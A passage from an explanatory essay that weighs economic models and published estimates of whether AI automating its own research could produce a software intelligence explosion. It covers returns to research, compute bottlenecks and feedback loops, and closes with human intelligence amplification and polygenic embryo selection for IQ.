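Diminishing returns alone therefore can't rule out an explosion. They are present whenever β is above zero, but prevent acceleration only when β is at least as large as λ. Even Bloom's figure for chips suggests a high *r*, of about 5, because an 18-fold increase in research (a little over four doublings) produced about 21 doublings of the transistor count. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of 5 to 7 for the price of computing power, but warn that these may be too high because factories also learned from experience and saved money by growing larger.

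### What different values of *r* would mean

Suppose λ is 1, so duplicated effort is not a problem. If *r* is 1.2, one doubling of efficiency takes 1/1.2 doublings of cumulative research. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, times as much research as the one before. The workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes 1.78/2 as long, or about 11% less time. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the last and takes about 19% longer.

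The table shows how these differences add up when the first doubling takes a month. It also includes the lowest and highest values of *r* in a range that Davidson and Houlden (discussed below) consider.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 1,500 years | 49 million years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 2 years | 14 years |
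| 1.0 | the same | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |

As with the exponent *p*, values just above and just below the threshold produce similar growth at first. Even at 0.8, where progress eventually fizzles out, efficiency would rise more than 100-fold in the first year.

Duplicated effort brings the results in the other rows closer to the middle row. If λ is 0.5 and *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the last, instead of 11% less. With the same λ and an *r* of 0.8, each takes about 9% longer, instead of 19%. The threshold for *r* stays at 1 because the definition of *r* already includes λ.

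### How much of Thorstad's case remains

The Jones equation is an answer to the argument from falling research productivity only while *r* stays above 1, so Thorstad's demand for evidence that fast growth would last is still reasonable. Eth and Davidson agree that *r* must eventually fall, reaching zero when no better software is possible for the available hardware, but they don't know how quickly.

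If *r* declines slowly, a very large explosion could still happen. Suppose *r* starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.02 with each doubling, and the first doubling takes a month. Progress accelerates for about ten doublings, until each takes 17 days, and then slows. The nineteenth doubling takes about a month again, but by its end efficiency has risen about 500,000-fold in 14 months. If *r* falls by 0.1 with each doubling instead, the fourth doubling already takes longer than the first, and by its end efficiency has risen only 16-fold. Both rates of decline are hypothetical, and the historical averages that researchers use to calculate *r* are weak evidence of how it will change.

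Writing *L* = *C* · *A* also assumes that AI can do every part of the research and that more labour is useful without more compute for experiments. If some tasks still need people, or experiments limit the pace, *r* overstates the feedback.

A higher *A* means more work from the same computers, and in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks it may be a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mix of the two. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are less sure whether accounting for intelligence would raise or lower the estimate. Greater intelligence might help research far more than greater numbers would. They note that infinitely many copies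 of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world. But intelligence may also have grown more slowly than efficiency.

Eth and Davidson define an improvement in capability as one doubling of software if it increases the output of AI researchers as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This definition puts smarter and more numerous researchers on one scale, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the value of being smarter.

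### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast some kind of software improved with how fast the research behind it grew. If the software's efficiency doubled seven times while cumulative research doubled five times, *r* is 1.4.

Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, made such comparisons for several kinds of software, including chess programs and computer vision (software that recognises images). For vision, they measured research by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI. Ho and Whitfill counted papers and added an estimate for language models. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, based their value on vision but allowed a wider range. The table combines figures from Eth and Davidson's review with a comparison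 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The sources calculate their ranges differently.

| Source | Software | Central estimate of *r* | Range | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | The programs do not use deep learning |
| Erdil and colleagues | Vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | The number of authors may not track useful research |
| Davidson and Houlden | Vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Vision may differ from the leading AI systems |
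| Ho and Whitfill | Vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Papers leave out much of the work |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ideas from other fields are missing |
| Eth and Davidson | Leading AI in general | none | 1–4 | Partly a judgement about unmeasured gains |

Eth and Davidson's range is high because they adjust the historical figures upwards. Most of those figures concern the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard. Developers can also improve a model after training, for example with better tools and prompts, and they can find improvements that make it more capable instead of reducing the compute it needs. Eth and Davidson think each of these might double *r*. Their argument is plausible, but the sizes of the adjustments are rough guesses, and without them the case for an *r* well above 1 is much weaker.

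Estimates for other kinds of software are very different. Erdil and colleagues' central estimate is 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method for finding the best way to use limited resources, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Neither depends on deep learning. For reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, the estimate is 1.6, but it measures savings in data rather than compute.

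Research inputs are hard to measure even for the most relevant field. Ho and Whitfill point out that a count of language papers leaves out the computer vision research behind much of residual connections, a technique language models use. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out university research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the measured growth in research for the same progress, and so raise the estimate of *r*. For output, Ho and Whitfill have only an average rate of improvement, so they have to assume that software improved steadily.

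### The part played by compute

A more serious problem with the historical record is that researchers had more compute almost every year, so some of the progress these estimates attribute to researchers may have come from more and larger experiments. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth in compute.

Ho and Whitfill try to separate the two with figures from OpenAI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, compute about 3.7-fold, and the training efficiency of language models about threefold. They estimate that compute made up about two-thirds of research spending and give it that weight in research input. The resulting *r* is just under 1, even before any correction for holding compute fixed.

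For that correction, they assume that research output is proportional to *L*^(1/3) · *K*^(2/3), where *K* is the compute for experiments. With *K* fixed, eight times as many researchers produce only twice as much research. The effective returns are then a third of *r*, so an explosion would need an *r* above 3. Their central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their central estimates are then below 1.

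This is the most damaging objection to the optimistic estimates, but it may lower them too far. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. If the compute needed for a useful experiment fell as fast as efficiency rose, effective experimental compute would grow along with AI labour, and the factor of three would disappear. Eth and Davidson add that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, from models that used less than a thousandth of the compute.

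They also admit that experiments may have to grow with the best models to stay useful. An idea that works in a tiny model may fail in a large one, and as the leading models advance, researchers may no longer learn much from testing an old one. The adjustment is therefore between none and a factor of three, depending on how well small experiments can substitute for large ones. Given that range, the published estimates don't establish whether the true value is above or below 1.

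People still do much of the research, so whether the present feedback is strong enough is a separate question. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an index of AI capabilities compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. The calculation is rough, and they see signs that the figure has been rising.

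### How large and fast an explosion could be

Davidson and Houlden modeled what would follow once AI could do all AI research. Their model depends mainly on how much faster research would then become, on *r*, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They ran the model many times with values drawn at random from ranges they chose for these quantities. They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent pace, including the gains that came from more compute.

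The distance to the limits is the least certain part. To estimate it, the authors interviewed people about how software might improve after it learned as efficiently as the human brain. In a reply to a reader, one of them accepted that the uncertainty is much wider than they had modelled, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

A rough comparison by Eth and Davidson suggests that the limits on training efficiency are not close. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10²⁶. Matching the brain's efficiency would cut the computation needed for training by a factor of nearly 100, and later systems, with larger training runs, would have more room to improve. But the figure for the brain is very uncertain, and software on today's chips may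 not be able to learn as efficiently as brains do.

How far software is from its limits affects the size of an explosion more than its duration. With an *r* of 1.2 and a first doubling that takes a month, efficiency reaches a thousand times its starting level after 6.3 months. Another thousandfold improvement, if the limits allowed it, would take only two more months. Misjudging the limits by a factor of a thousand would therefore barely change when progress stopped, but it could completely change what the final systems were able to do.

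### Spillovers between fields

So far *r* has described only software research. Davidson and colleagues (2026) study networks of fields that improve one another. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on that work, describe it as a general theory of how such networks and the wider economy feed back into growth, applied to AI.

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for accelerating growth in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Better algorithms can speed up the search for further algorithms by several routes, such as by making AI a more capable researcher. The strength of each route is the product of the elasticities of its steps, and the total feedback is the sum of the strengths of all the routes. Growth accelerates if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1% in total.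 One weak step weakens its whole route, but several weak routes can together provide enough feedback for growth to accelerate.

For example, suppose that *r* is only 0.6 in both software and chips, so neither field could sustain an acceleration alone. If AI researchers work on both, a doubling of cumulative research in each field doubles software efficiency 0.6 times and the computing power of chips 0.6 times. AI labour depends on the product of the two, so it doubles 1.2 times, which puts the combined loop above the threshold.

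The example assumes that new chips arrive as soon as someone designs them. Companies also have to manufacture and install them, so the combined loop would run much more slowly than one that changes only software. An *r* above 1 across several fields could therefore produce an explosion eventually, but not soon.

Spillovers can also weaken the case for a software intelligence explosion inside a single company. If language models improved partly because of ideas from universities and other branches of AI, a company that automated only its own research would speed up just some of the sources of its past progress. It could also assign automated researchers to the neighbouring fields, but it would then have to spread the same compute across more fields.

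## Why one kind of gain cannot replace the other

Estimates of *r* usually treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, objects to this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which is the source of the comparison between first-year students and one outstanding scientist. He splits AI progress into two kinds and works out whether a lot of one could make up for a lack of the other.

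### Efficiency and task share

Task share, which Tadepalli calls capability, is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the useful research output that one unit of compute yields on those tasks. Suppose an AI system can write the code for an experiment but can't judge which experiments are worth running. Its efficiency at coding doubles if a new version writes the same code with half the compute, but task share rises only if the new version can also do a new task, such as choosing the experiments.

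This is close to the distinction between speed and quality, but not the same. Faster thinking and extra copies count as efficiency, but so does better work on a task AI could already do. Within a single task, Tadepalli treats an AI that does outstanding work as equivalent to one that does adequate work with less compute. He admits this brings back the problem of the first-year students on a smaller scale, but finds the equivalence easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. It is hardest to accept for tasks like choosing research directions, where an AI far better than any human would count only as more efficient.

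Unlike Tadepalli, Eth and Davidson count greater competence at an old task as an improvement in capability, so the two sets of capability figures don't measure the same thing.

### Weak links

Tadepalli's model derives from a model of the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017). That paper builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of slower sectors, perhaps including many services, grows. Growth then depends less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

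Aghion and his co-authors model production as a set of many tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 0, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies. If σ is above 1, producers can do without some tasks. They assume that σ is below 1, which makes the tasks complements. The scarcest tasks then limit output, however abundant the others become.

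When machines take over a task, the people who did it move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets more labour. But the machines then have to cover more tasks, so each automated task gets less capital. In a growing economy this dilution is temporary, because people keep building more machines.

Aghion and colleagues then applied the model to research. If ideas get harder to find, automating some research tasks once raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year raises the growth rate too, because the same researchers concentrate on fewer tasks each year. If machines took over 10% of the remaining tasks each year, the number of researchers per remaining task would double about every six and a half years.

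In the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, incomes would become infinite by a definite date if machines did every research task and the stock of machines kept growing with the economy. The paper also gives an example of a singularity without complete automation.

### Two ceilings on research

Tadepalli applies the same structure to AI research, but with a fixed stock of compute in place of capital. He thinks compute would grow too slowly to matter over the short periods in which people fear an explosion. In his model, compute means only the chips that run artificial researchers, not those used for training or experiments.

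Let *L* be the number of human researchers, *X* the amount of AI labour in the same units, and α the task share. As long as AI labour is plentiful enough for people to leave the automated tasks to it, research output is

*R* = [α^(1/σ) · *X*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · *L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

If there is too little AI labour for that, people help with the automated tasks, and output is *L* + *X*. The table uses these formulas with Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ. Output is 1 when the human staff work alone.

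| Task share | AI labour 10 times the human staff | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

Each row shows what greater efficiency can do with the task share fixed. If AI can do only half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises output to just 5.9, because people still have to do the other half. The general ceiling is

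*L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

If tasks could not replace each other at all, this ceiling would be 2 for a task share of 50%. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when half of a project cannot be sped up.

Each column shows how output changes as AI can do a larger share of the tasks, with the amount of AI labour fixed. When AI labour is worth ten times the human staff, output cannot exceed 11, the total of human and AI labour combined. Going from 90% to 99% of the tasks then adds almost nothing, because the same artificial researchers have to cover more work. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because only these gains enlarge the artificial workforce when compute is fixed.

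Over a limited range, the two kinds of gain can make up for each other. If AI can do 99% of tasks, AI labour worth 100 times the human staff raises output to 101 times its starting level. If AI can do only 90% of tasks, its labour must be worth about 190 times the human staff to reach the same output. But at that share, no gain in efficiency could raise output to 400 times its starting level.

For progress to keep accelerating, both ceilings must rise fast enough. Let η be the percentage by which efficiency rises when the general level of AI technology rises by 1%, and let μ be the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks falls. As in the Jones equation, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for improvements getting harder to find. The two conditions are

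efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

task-share returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns are *r* for the software that runs artificial researchers. Task-share returns are how many times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles each time cumulative research doubles. The lower of the two determines the long-run outcome. If efficiency returns are 3 and task-share returns are 0.9, progress may speed up for a while, but it eventually slows because the human-only tasks hold up everything else.

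In this model, an explosion is possible even though AI never does every task, if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough. When both conditions hold, technology becomes infinite by a definite date. This result assumes that improvements take effect instantly, as other continuous models do.

### What recent progress implies

Tadepalli estimates both returns from growth rates. By his central estimate, AI's efficiency on a fixed set of tasks has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

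Task share is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. To convert this into a task share, he assumes that AI can do every task shorter than some length and none longer, and that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution. Under that distribution, each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining human-only work, which he estimates at 60%. If half the work were still human-only, the next doubling would reduce that share to about 20% of all work, and the one after that to about 8%.

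He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to increased training compute, which gives task-share returns of 3.45. He then draws the six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges meant to cover the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Task-share returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
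| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, so a software intelligence explosion happened in those. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only task share in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%.

The 49% depends on how Tadepalli chose the ranges and doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong, so it is not the probability of an explosion. His estimate of efficiency growth, for example, is a weighted average of four sources, with half the weight on a study of the prices of running openly available models. Two other defensible weightings would put the result on opposite sides of the threshold. Equal weights would lower the central efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.92, and dropping the lowest source while keeping the other weights in proportion would raise them to 1.26.

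Tadepalli's firmer result is that efficiency probably has the lower of the two returns, as it did in 80% of the draws. Both returns are calculated by dividing by the growth of research staff, so an error in that figure cannot change which one is lower. He also calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

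Of his four sources, Gundlach and colleagues give by far the lowest estimate. They retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a roughly 6,900-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of only about 2.6 was independent of the size of the training run. The rest came from innovations whose benefit depended on scale, so some of the measured progress might stop if compute stopped growing. If we count only the part that was independent of scale, efficiency returns would be about 0.1.

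### Assumptions behind the task share

Tadepalli fitted the Pareto distribution to only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, so research projects that last for months are far outside the range of the data.

When he fitted the distribution to all tasks longer than an hour, each doubling of the horizon automated only about 30% of the remaining work. Task-share returns would then be about 1.4, with his other central values unchanged. If he instead kept the original distribution but assumed that tasks couldn't replace each other at all, returns would be about 1.3. Under both pessimistic assumptions, they would be about 0.5. His central estimate is towards the optimistic end of his ranges, since the median across the random draws is only 2.01.

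The length of a task may also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. An expert might take ten minutes to judge which of two research directions is more promising, and that judgement could be harder to automate than a week of routine programming. If the tasks left to humans are short but difficult, humans would still limit the pace of progress even if AI could complete longer tasks.

Tadepalli also assumes that the elasticities η and μ stay constant, however advanced AI becomes. Cunningham and colleagues give reasons to expect "growth spurts" instead, in which AI rapidly improves some parts of AI software and then has to wait for others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, training still needs 50.5% of the original compute, so overall efficiency has not quite doubled. Some parts also have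 little room to improve, such as code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip and so can only become twice as fast.

The model's estimate could also be too low. If AI could do every research task, the human bottleneck would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain. That condition held in 56% of the draws, so in this model complete automation would make an explosion somewhat more likely, but far from certain. Tadepalli says his model is unsuited to complete automation, which some forecasters expect within a few years.

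### Whether labour can replace experiments

The largest omission from Tadepalli's model is the compute needed to run experiments, and he accepts that a shortage of it could be one of the biggest obstacles to an intelligence explosion.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) assumes that AI can already replace every human researcher. In its model, σ measures how easily research labour can replace research compute, not how easily one task can replace another. With compute fixed, the condition for an explosion depends on σ.

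| Relation between labour and compute | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | *r* above 1 |
| Borderline (σ equal to 1) | *r* multiplied by labour's weight in research above 1 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | Improvements that become easier to find as software gets better |

Ho and Whitfill's correction in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which required an *r* above 3, is based on the case in the middle row. The condition in the bottom row is much harder to meet, because it requires improvements to become easier to find. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could already have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

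They tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is 1, a company that minimises its costs will double its compute per employee. If σ is higher, the company will more than double its compute per employee, because it can easily use compute in place of people. If σ is 0, the company will keep its compute per employee the same.

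Whitfill and Wu collected 27 annual observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose even faster than the relative price fell. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, at 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes.

Their second calculation used the same data but counted experiments close in size to the company's leading models, instead of units of compute. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though compute became cheaper. If labour could easily have replaced these experiments, companies should have shifted towards labour, but Whitfill and Wu found no sign that they had. They estimated σ at −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from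 zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would be useless without also running more of these large experiments.

The two results differ because the first applies if researchers can learn what they need from a fixed amount of computation, while the second applies if experiments have to grow along with the leading models.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of the ratio of research compute to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so any response to prices could appear only in staff numbers. They warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The assumed ratio is doubtful even for OpenAI in 2024, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the company's research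 and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

The higher estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. Both later joined Cunningham and colleagues in describing their findings as inconclusive.

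### Working around a shortage of compute

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) begins with the version of the objection that it presents as most damaging. Economists have estimated σ, a measure of how easily labour replaces capital, in other industries, and one estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7. If σ were also 0.7 in AI research, adding researchers without adding compute could speed up research only to a fixed maximum. The table shows this maximum, as a multiple of the present pace, when labour and compute start with equal weight.

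| σ | Maximum speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | no maximum |

The result is extremely sensitive to σ, which economists have estimated only where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold. An explosion would change that ratio by many powers of ten. Forethought also argues that a maximum of six times is implausible, because unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the software. This argument relies on intuition, and a sceptic could accept the low maximum.

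The estimates from other industries are also about adding workers, not making them better or faster. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much a company's progress would speed up if all its researchers were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was a factor of six. If that is right, better researchers might partly make up for a lack of compute where more researchers could not, but eight people's guesses are weak evidence.

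Over about ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. Forethought also replies that progress in algorithms should have slowed if these experiments were essential. This is evidence against the extreme reading of Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. But the number of researchers and total compute both grew during those years, so it doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

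*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test, which is evidence against relying on small experiments.

Finally, Forethought suggests that researchers could favour the methods that need the fewest large experiments, such as writing better scaffolds or producing better training data. An explosion would need only one such method to remain available. That is plausible, but the method would also have to produce large enough gains, and fast improvement loops that leave the underlying model unchanged may soon run out of improvements.

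Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, so compute would limit an explosion only in its later stages. But the limit might appear sooner. With a thousand times as much labour and the same compute, progress would be about 32 times as fast if σ were 1, but only about 10 times as fast if it were 0.83. With 100,000 times as much labour, the figures would be about 316 and 20. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion despite these bottlenecks at 10–40%, defining an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

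### Three feedback loops

A shortage of compute need not be permanent, because AI can help produce more of it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI researches and designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

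| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress would accelerate, together with the loops above | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model | About 50% | 10 trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 75% | A further millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% | A further 100,000-fold |

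Forethought based these odds on its own judgement, assuming that AI has taken over all the work in the relevant loops and leaving out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

The software loop can relieve a shortage of compute for running artificial researchers and small experiments. It does not let a company run more experiments at the size of its leading models if better software also increases those models' effective size. The company could avoid this by holding its models' ability constant for a while and using the compute it saves to test more ideas.

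Only the two chip loops add physical computing power. Chip technology would help sooner than chip production, because existing factories can start making some new designs within weeks. But Forethought estimates that it would take about a year to make enough AI chips to replace the existing stock. Chip production could add far more in the end, since twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials did not run short.

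Both chip loops also need AI to do a wider range of work than the software loop does. Much of the knowledge behind chip technology passes from one specialist to another and isn't available as training data, and chip production needs advanced robots. Tadepalli's problem of human-only tasks could therefore be more serious in the chip loops, which would relieve the shortage, than in software.

Money can buy more compute before AI automates any of this. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better AI earns more revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips make AI better. This is already happening, and they cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes nearly four years, far too long to sustain an explosion that is supposed to happen within months.

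To run more experiments at the size of their leading models, companies would also have to avoid putting all their new chips into larger training runs. Over the decade that Forethought describes, the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of compute, so the extra chips did not allow more of these experiments.

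## Whether augmented human minds could drive an explosion

People could in principle go through the same cycle of self-improvement as AI, if each generation used its added intelligence to find better ways of raising intelligence. Whether this could become an explosion depends on how much each method adds to the quality and speed of thought, and on how long improved people take to start improving the methods.

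### Starting from a working mind

Vinge expected intelligence amplification to be the easier route because engineers can add to human minds that already work, without first having to understand what a mind is and build one. He counted every improvement in access to information as a small gain in intelligence, and wrote in 1993 that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. His suggestions included chess teams of people and computers, and software that would make groups more effective than their members. He thought the internet was developing fastest and might lead to the Singularity first.

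Chalmers agrees that enhanced brains could start an explosion. But he expects biological tissue to limit the speed of thought, and the brain's architecture may limit the quality of thought too. He therefore calls enhancement that keeps a biological core "at best a first stage". Eventually people would replace the core or design new systems without one.

Hutter similarly argued that if a brain were joined to a computer, only the computer could explode. If the brain does a tenth of the pair's thinking, Amdahl's law limits the pair to ten times its original speed, however fast the computer becomes. Going faster would require shifting more of the work to the computer, until the brain contributed almost nothing.

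*The Biointelligence Explosion* is more optimistic about biology. It predicts that people will use stem cells to grow extra brain tissue, beyond the limits of the birth canal and skull, and that the larger brains will then expand themselves further. But it also expects these people to have neurochips and computer interfaces. Chalmers would count anyone with such implants as partly artificial, so the prediction doesn't show that biology alone could sustain an explosion.

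Vinge, Chalmers and Hutter could all be right, because Vinge's argument is about the easiest place to begin, while Chalmers and Hutter address how far the process could go. An existing brain provides a head start but is also the hardest part of the system to speed up.

### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and implant one or more of the embryos. Parents could choose an embryo by its polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or IQ. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

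In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated how much choosing among embryos might raise a child's IQ. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among one couple's embryos and simulated ten million couples, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper. Implanting the best of ten embryos raised IQ by an average of 11.5 points compared with a random choice. Nobody could yet predict IQ from an embryo's genes well enough to do this.

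The average gain depends on the size of the batch and the accuracy of the score:

gain = *i* · *R* · 15 / √2

Here *i* is how far the best embryo is above the average of its batch, in standard deviations, which is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. *R*² is the share of IQ variance in the population that the score predicts through a person's own genes. The formula divides by √2 because genetic variance within a family is half that in the population. Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 points correspond to an *R*² of 50%.

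Later estimates are lower. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* describes a study in which researchers paired unrelated people as virtual couples and simulated their embryos. Choosing the best of ten embryos with the scores available at the time raised predicted IQ by about three points. Choosing the best of five, a more realistic number, raised it by about 2.5.

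The main scientific dispute is about prediction within families. A score based on the general population can reflect differences in upbringing as well as the effects of a child's own genes. For example, a variant that is common in wealthy families will predict success at school even if it does nothing to the brain, but it won't help parents choose between two embryos that would grow up in the same home. Emily Merchant of UC Davis notes that a score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5% among siblings.

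*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a large study of siblings by Howe and colleagues to calculate an upper limit on what this type of polygenic score can predict. Even the best possible score would predict only about 14% of IQ differences within families, so selecting from ten embryos would raise IQ by about six points. For comparison, when one person takes an IQ test twice in a month, the two results differ by eight points on average.

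A newer score comes close to that ceiling. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* tested whether siblings with higher polygenic scores also did better on a reasoning test, using 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health database. The correlation was 0.41 in the population and 0.36 within families, so the score kept most of its predictive power. The within-family figure corresponds to about 12.6% of IQ differences. After the researchers added 736 pairs of American children and corrected for the unreliability of short tests, the correlation rose to 0.45, or about 20% of differences.

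The correction is reasonable, because genes affect lasting ability, not luck on the day of a test. It also means the two sources disagree less about genetics than their figures suggest, since the 14% ceiling applies to uncorrected test results. A more serious weakness is that the score's developers sell it and have kept part of their method secret, so other scientists can't fully check its accuracy. The score also works less well for some groups. Among African American children, the correlation was 64% as large.

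The table applies the formula to each of these values.

| Basis | IQ differences predicted | Points gained from best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier scores | 4.9% | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Newer score, uncorrected | 12.6% | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Ceiling from the sibling study | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Newer score, corrected | 20% | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 |

Companies already sell this service. Nucleus Genomics predicts embryos' intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Its model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the best embryo is only about seven points above the average, which is what parents could expect from choosing at random.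 *How to Make Superbabies* puts the expected gain from another company, Heliospect, at three to seven points, depending mainly on the number of embryos.

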